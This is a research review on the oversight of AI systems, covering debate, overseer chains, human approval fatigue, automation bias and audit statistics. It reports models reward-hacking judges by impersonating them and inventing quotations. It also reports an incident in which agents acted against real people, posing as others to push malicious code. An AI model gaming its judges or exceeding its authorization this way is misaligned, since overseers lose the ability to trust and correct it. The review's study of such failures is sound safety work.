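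The critic and judge in these experiments always came from the same model family, and Elasky and colleagues note that the two models' failures may be highly correlated. A commenter on their post objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like the grader's assistant than an opponent. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if the critic were rewarded for winning.

### Training models to debate

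Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary setup, the judge's approval was the only source of reward, and the model soon learned to exploit it. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's verdicts had become less and less informative.

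In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge read each solution and critique and voted eight times. If a share *r* of the votes went to the solution, its writer earned *r* and the critic earned 1 − *r*. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards.

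The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training. Training past the peak reduced accuracy less with debate.

The critic also exploited the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players, and they limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack nearly all of them. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the other player of misreading the question. Giving that player a chance to reply helped the judge recover.

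Training against an opponent made some of the judge's errors harder to exploit, and the rules of the game had to address others. It is less clear what happens to errors that the players and the judge all share. One model played both sides, and the judge had a similar design and training data. If the model could not identify the error in a wrong solution, the critic had no valid criticism to make. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the critic correct labels during training and rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent, so even a critic that has the right answer may struggle to convince the judge.

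### Resolving disagreements

Another approach is to stop rewarding models for winning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models to find the exact point on which they differed. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gave the final answer.

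On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, the average results were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both consultants argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, 8 of them by a statistically significant margin. But it did slightly worse on average than always taking the better consultant's answer. The judge mattered very little, because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their answer. With stronger judges, ordinary debate did slightly better.

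Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start. This is sensible for studying disagreements, but it excludes every question on which the two models shared an error. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 700, exactly one is right on 200, both give the same wrong answer on 80, and they give different wrong answers on 20. A method that settles 62% of the 200 disputes correctly raises the total to 824 right answers. It is never applied to the 80 questions with shared errors, because the models don't disagree on them.

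The method can also create shared errors. In what Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the consultant with the right answer gives it up, and both consultants settle on the wrong one. The judge then sees a consensus instead of the disagreement that could have warned of an error. Keeping the models' original answers would let a person see that disagreement later.

### Chains of overseers

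Oversight gets harder as the system pulls ahead of its overseer. Engels and colleagues measured this by having models of different ability play oversight games against each other. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of G in a game and its opponent has H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees has a 50% chance of success, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers then estimated how skill in each game depends on a model's general ability. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game in which villagers must find a hidden enemy), 10.0% in detecting backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. All four rates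 fell further for stronger systems.

Debate did best partly because better judges won more often while better debaters did not, at least on the main set of questions. The game assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other. That assumption would fail if they cooperated to deceive the judge or were wrong about the same thing.

A large gap in ability between overseer and model can be divided into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success to get the overall probability. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. The table shows the results for a total gap of 400 points, assuming that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability.

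| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

A chain helps only if the task favors the overseer to begin with, and even then it soon stops helping.

Multiplying separately measured success rates also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If they are correlated, the true overall success rate can be higher or lower than the calculated one, depending on how the steps are combined. The next table shows the chance of overall success with three overseers that each succeed 90% of the time.

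| | All three must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| All fail on the same cases | 90% | 90% |

When the three overseers' failures are concentrated in the same cases, all three succeed together more often. This helps if all three must succeed, but it removes the benefit of having three if they serve as backups for each other. The second column applies to a developer who hopes that a later overseer will catch what an earlier one missed.

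Errors can also pass down a chain of overseers, because each overseer helps to produce the next and, as the weak-to-strong experiments showed, a student can learn some of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose each link succeeds 90% of the time when researchers test it with a sound overseer, but only 70% when its overseer has inherited a blind spot. If the second and third overseers have both inherited blind spots, the three-link chain's success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%, instead of 73%. The first link may have looked like a success because whoever checked it had the same blind spot.

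### Where new information comes from

Voting and group discussion mostly draw on opinions the models already hold, so they are unlikely to correct an error that every model shares. They can remove random errors, and a mixed group can sometimes bring out a correct minority view. Disagreement resolution examines the evidence more closely, but only after the models have disagreed.

Debate can help the judge more, because a critic may point out a fact or contradiction that the judge would have missed, and training can give the critic an incentive to look for one. This information is new to the judge but not to the models as a group, so debate is limited by the critic's own knowledge. Each step in a chain of overseers has a similar limit.

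The most direct test would be to collect questions that the debaters and the judge all get wrong in the same way when asked separately, then count how often a debate ends with the right answer. None of these experiments isolates such questions. Success would probably depend on whether arguing leads a model to do a calculation or check a case that it skipped the first time. Success seems much less likely when all the models have learned an obscure fact wrongly.

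Evidence from outside the models can correct those errors too. A critic can quote a document, propose an input on which a program should fail, or name a measurement that would settle the dispute, and someone can then look at the result. For example, Elasky and colleagues saw from their debate transcripts that some of a programming benchmark's tests did not match its written instructions, so they went back to the instructions and corrected the benchmark.

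## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI systems?

People can provide the outside evidence that a group of similar models lacks, because they can test a claim against something other than text. Many plans for using AI safely end with a person approving the result. But that person adds protection only by rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones, and in many experiments people do this poorly.

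### Approving one action after another

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people respond. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

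The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who clicked through without reading would get through more requests and so may have been more common among those who reached 50.

The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was deciding whether to make the classifier the default. A full comparison would need to measure how often people and the classifier each blocked safe commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

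In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. A plan may be easier to judge because users can compare it with what they wanted, while a single command is a small technical step. Many users avoid permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

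Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, and a model graded the harm.

### Deferring to the machine

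Even an expert examining a single case closely may accept a machine's answer and overlook the evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

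A better AI system can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from a system whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

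The AI was always wrong in the final stage, so every correct answer there meant rejecting its advice. The physicians therefore rejected it in more than half of the cases, but most did not report that anything had changed, so an organization could not have relied on most of them to report the change.

One group of physicians had to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep the AI's answer from shaping a physician's first judgment. But in the final stage, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so some of that gap could be chance, and the result is better evidence that the technique failed to help than that it did harm.

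Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests that the order does matter. It reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. These findings are compatible, because deferring less makes people more accurate only if they can tell when the system is wrong. For example, a physician who cannot interpret a heart sound gains little by recording a guess before seeing the AI system's answer.

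The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems would in practice. In the final stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual information, which may itself have made the cases harder. They call their results initial evidence.

People can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss correct recommendations in favor of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. Telling such physicians to be more skeptical of AI could lead them to dismiss more correct recommendations without catching more of the wrong ones.

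### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People should catch more mistakes when they have enough time and access to other sources than when they click through requests. Recchia and colleagues tested this after reexamining a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. That result suggested that even simple conversation could help people oversee a more knowledgeable system.

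Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts and found that people were less accurate on general-knowledge questions when their conversations with the model were longer. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer otherwise. The pattern doesn't prove this, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, where people would rarely have known the answer already.

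A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can do better than either would alone, even with no skill at finding the model's mistakes. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right, while a person knows the answers to 30, including nine that the model gets wrong. Together they get 79 right. This kind of oversight stops working once the person doesn't know the answers to any of the questions the model gets wrong. If a stronger model gets 95 right and the person doesn't know the answers to the other five, the person corrects nothing.

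In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to answer difficult two-choice questions. Those who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, worse than the model's own 75%. Others who also read arguments the model had written for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people much more time. It had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they followed the same steps:

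1. They stated how likely they thought each of two answers was.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their estimates.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI.
5. They gave their final estimates.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, the participants answered 73% or 74% correctly, depending on their group, which is about what they would have scored by copying the model.

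Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. Many participants took finding nothing against the model's answer as evidence that it was right. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

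Searching for mistakes and finding none can justify slightly more confidence. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an answer, and research would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Their confidence should rise to about 80% if they find no contradiction and fall to about 33% if they find one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing.

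The research still helped somewhat, because participants moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 wrote to guide their research, but these did not improve accuracy. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a nonexpert find the right answer. People who follow a research plan from the model they are checking may look in the wrong places.

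The participants were not specialists, and GPT-4 is an old model. Experts would probably have found more of its errors. But developers also want people to oversee systems on questions those people could not answer themselves, where even experts may be in the same position as these freelancers.

### Losing the skill to take over

Concern about people supervising machines long predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work and a person had to watch it and take over when something went wrong. She argued that automation removes the practice that teaches operators their job and leaves them with the hardest parts of it.

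An operator who has spent months watching a machine may have lost the fine timing needed to run the process by hand. But the operator takes over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that.

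People also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

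Her argument also applies to operators who stay alert. Companies install a computer because it makes some decisions better than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow every step as quickly as the computer, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because human judgment that was not good enough to make the decision may not be good enough to check it.

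Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Companies whose experienced programmers now review AI-written code could face the same problem when those programmers retire.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the attention, judgment and expertise that the job requires, and that the design of current agents makes this worse. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success, a tired person's hasty approvals become training data. The next model may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

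Mitchell and colleagues offer uneven evidence. They do not demonstrate the feedback loop, though it is plausible given how readily models learn to exploit judges. Some of their evidence for mental decline comes from personal accounts, and one of their sources on approval fatigue is a website with no named author. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this does not show that those people became worse at finding errors.

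They expect some readers to object that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference might make adapting harder, but only studies that follow people over time could show whether they adapt.

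Some evidence of that kind comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. A Polish study that Mitchell and colleagues cite looked at 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before the change, and in 22.4% afterward. But the study covered only the three months before and the three months after, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

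A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth five millimeters or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
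|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the inexperienced group's results before and after AI were almost identical. The experienced group's changes were within the margin of error, and a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in that group. However, AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

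There is therefore stronger evidence for approval fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The difference matters because reviewers can recover from fatigue by taking a break but need practice to regain a lost skill.

Experienced people also take shortcuts for reasons other than lost skill. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents. The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the agent also wrote the tests, they could contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

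Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers they studied worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. Most were also experienced programmers at well-resourced organizations, and people with less time or expertise would probably have more trouble overseeing AI systems.

### Are people and AI better together?

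Many experiments have compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI. Their smaller 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

Both analyses use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive number in this table means people working with AI did better.

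| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually performed better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.35 means the average combination scores higher than only about 36% of the group it is compared with. The pattern still holds with generative AI, although the 2026 analysis could compare the combination with the better of the two in only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few studies tested AI alone.

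Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on content creation. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2022 and 2023 studies showed no overall effect. In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those studies could explain the difference.

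A person can lower overall accuracy even while catching many errors. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The person changes accuracy by

(1 − a)·c − a·w

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who corrects half of its mistakes but spoils 8% of its right answers lowers accuracy to 87.8%. To avoid lowering accuracy, the person could spoil no more than about 5.6% of the right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%, or one right answer in 200. As systems improve, people have to become much more selective about when to overrule them.

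Oversight could be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, for example when a person catches half of the AI's dangerous mistakes and adds only inconvenient ones. The person can also send a doubtful case for further review instead of replacing the AI's answer. The meta-analyses show that adding a person doesn't automatically improve decisions, but they don't measure how well people stop rare and serious errors.

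AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a model from another family checked further samples. This evidence about human oversight therefore depends largely on AI-only supervision, and the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors.

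### Mistakes that people did catch

People have sometimes stopped an agent when no automated check did. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a simulated hacking challenge. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were deliberately turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and posed as several people to pressure a maintainer, someone who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

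AISI learned of the incident when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. No automated reviewer was checking the agent's proposals, so the case doesn't show that the maintainer outperformed one. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

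The maintainer probably had two advantages over the Claude Code testers. The proposal came from a stranger, which gave the maintainer a reason to be suspicious, and deciding whether to accept it was the maintainer's job. The testers were approving a series of small steps by a tool they were using to get something else done. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also caught several of their AI analysts' errors, particularly where they could compare a claim with the record. Experienced researchers probably still judge safety proposals better than models do, if the estimates from *TASTE* are right.

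These successes can't show how often people catch AI mistakes. A refusal like the maintainer's is easy to recognize afterward, but an error that both the automated checks and the person miss may never be discovered.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

If people's errors were independent of AI errors, even a mediocre human reviewer would add some protection that another model might not. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this independence, because the testers and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

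| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.09, but that is larger than chance would easily explain. One likely reason is that some commands look less dangerous to both people and models.

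A system that required approval from both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have blocked 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they missed so many dangerous commands, and also because their errors overlapped with the classifier's.

People and models may also share errors because they learn from the same literature, data and conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues. A scientist who learned a mistaken claim from a textbook is unlikely to correct a model that learned it from the same textbook. This argument gives a reason to expect shared errors but does not measure how common they are. People also learn from experience that is never written down, which could make their errors less like those of models.

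Seeing a model's answer also makes people's judgments depend on it. If the radiologists had read the images independently, and their unaided accuracy of 80% had carried over to the cases with wrong suggestions, they would have caught about 80% of those errors. With the suggestions in front of them, they caught between 20% and 45%, even though their knowledge had not changed.

A reviewer who privately asks a model for advice loses independence in the same way, and the organization may not know. A reviewer who would catch 60 of an agent's 100 errors unaided would catch only about 30 after asking the agent's own model about half of the cases and accepting its answers. A different model would help only to the extent that it avoids the same errors. Researchers already have trouble finding human judgments made without AI. Recchia and colleagues had to tell their participants not to use it, and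 Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a set of supposedly human answers because they suspected that models had written most of them.

Existing data can't separate these causes well. Kohli's data include human and model judgments of the same sentences, but the human judgments also supplied the answer key, so the data can't show where people and models were wrong together. A better experiment would use an independent answer key and have one group of people answer the same questions as the models, without AI help. A second group would see the models' answers first, and a third could consult any model they liked. The correlation between the first group's errors and the models' errors would show how much people and models already have in common, and any increase in the other two groups would come from the way people work with AI.

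## Which checks should stay with people, and how can they be made to work?

People are useful overseers when they know or can find out something the models don't know. Someone also has to answer for decisions that affect others, however accurate the models are. These two reasons for human oversight call for different work, often by different people.

### Information and accountability

Suppose a benefits office uses one model to decide claims and another to check the decisions. Both reject a claim because a pay record shows too much income. A caseworker who phones the employer may learn that the record belongs to someone else with the same name. That call supplies information neither model had. The office doesn't need to call about every claim, and if it later gets reliable data directly from employers, it may not need to call at all.

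Even if the models improve, the claimant will also need an official who can explain the rejection, hear an appeal and change the result. That official must have authority over the system, but doesn't have to be better than the models at reading pay records or look at every claim in advance.

Things go wrong when an organization gives both jobs to a person who clicks "approve". A reviewer with thirty seconds per claim has no time to phone anyone and no power to change the rules, but may still take the blame for a bad decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

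Amazon has proposed keeping accountability while dropping most approvals. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes the approach of Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer there. Each agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it acted for, and that person stays responsible for what it does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents, and that customers can run far more of them without human approvals. Knowing who is responsible may make people more careful about what they let an agent do, but it won't give them the information they need to prevent a mistake.

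### Checking cases on which the models agree

A common way to save reviewers' time is to send them only the cases on which two models disagree. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 5% of 10,000 cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They disagree on about 665 cases and are both wrong on about 168. If people settle every disagreement correctly, they review less than 7% of the cases and cut the error rate from 5% to 1.7%. Even perfect reviewers can't lower it further, because they never see the roughly 168 cases on which both models are wrong.

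To find those errors, people have to review some of the cases on which the models agree, chosen at random. If a share *r* of those cases is wrong, the chance that *n* reviews find no error is

(1 − r)^n

If the error rate is 1%, a review of 300 cases has about a 4.9% chance of finding no errors. So when an audit of 300 cases finds none, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, provided the reviewers are right. For audits of other sizes that find no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews.

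In the example, about 1.8% of the agreed cases are wrong, so an audit of 300 would find about five errors, and fewer than one in 200 such audits would find none. Correcting those five still leaves 163 errors, but the audit shows how common shared errors are and provides examples of them. If four of the five involve the same type of form, staff can search for other cases with that form.

A clean audit is less reassuring if reviewers miss errors. If they catch a share *s* of the errors in the work they check, the upper limit on the error rate has to be divided by *s*.

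| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest error rate consistent with 300 clean reviews |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 2% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test of command approvals | about 7.3% |

The relevant figure is the share of errors reviewers catch when both models made the same error. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of these than of other errors, because a case that misled two models may also mislead a person.

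Rare, severe failures require far larger audits.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.5 million hours |

If one agreed case in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a random audit of 300 would miss the problem 97% of the time. Reviewing every case that could do severe harm, plus a random sample of the rest, makes more sense. The developer should identify the dangerous cases by a plain fact, such as whether the action deletes data or moves money, because a model that misjudges a case may also misjudge how dangerous it is.

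### How many human labels a judge model can save

Developers also need human verdicts, or labels, to measure how accurate a model is overall. A judge model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, and a small set of human labels can correct its bias:

corrected accuracy = judge's average on unlabeled answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on labeled answers

For example, suppose the judge accepts 88% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers that people have also marked, the judge accepts 86% and the people accept 80%. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 82%.

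Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much human labeling this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. However many answers the judge marks, it can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2, so a job that would take 1,000 labels still takes at least 500.

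An example shows why the judge helps so little. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The judge marks those answers and also makes 100 mistakes. If it catches 70 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it misses 30, so it must make its other 70 mistakes by rejecting right answers. However many wrong answers it catches, it rejects the same number of right ones, so half of its rejections are false. At best, it catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 right ones. Then ρ² is about 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so people need to label about 556 answers instead of 1,000. If it catches only 50 wrong answers, they need to label about 800.

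Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on one test of general knowledge and one of chatbot answers. With judges that gave yes-or-no marks, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

The limit holds only if the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering. If a judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the factor could be as high as 20. This can happen when checking is much easier than solving, or when there is enough data to train a specialized judge. Choosing more carefully which answers to label may also help a little. The proof covers only the measurement of a model's average score, so a judge can still save people a lot of time in finding individual mistakes. The limit also applies to human markers who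 are less accurate than the model, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers.

An AI judge's high agreement with people doesn't remove the need for human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the correct marks 95% of the time could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5. It could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 10 points apart, and the best models often differ by only a few points.

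A correction that works for one model may not work for the next, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, so developers may need fresh labels for each model they compare. The judge's verdicts can't replace these labels, because the verdicts alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this for a standard way of modeling comparisons between answers, and proposes using a few trusted labels to test for the bias.

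The labels also have to come from people or another independent source. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 sets of code used to test the judge. A model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that most of the test therefore measured the judge's agreement with that model.

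### Designing human review

Reviewers are more likely to be useful if they have information that didn't come from the system they are checking. For a coding agent, that could be the user's original request, the changed files and the result of running the program, without the agent's explanation of why the change is safe. The evidence for this is only indirect. In the heart-sound trial, physicians did no better when they had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and Recchia's freelancers did no better when they were given research questions written by the model they were checking. Both results suggest that changing when people see the AI's answer matters less than giving them another way to check whether it is right.

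An organization can measure how well its reviewers do by planting errors among the real cases. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of them did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback.

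Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If they are easier to spot than real ones, the reviewers will look better than they are. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If a model writes the planted errors, it may leave out the kinds of mistakes that models don't recognize.

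Asking people for fewer approvals leaves them more attention for each one and may limit the approval fatigue that Anthropic's test suggested. A developer could require human approval for the agent's overall plan and for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. For everything else, the developer can limit the agent's permissions so that a mistake does little damage.

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence that people can review less without finding fewer problems. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system sent most scans to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported that radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the ordinary group. A radiologist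 still read every scan, including those the AI system scored as low risk. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from directing radiologists' time to the highest-risk scans.

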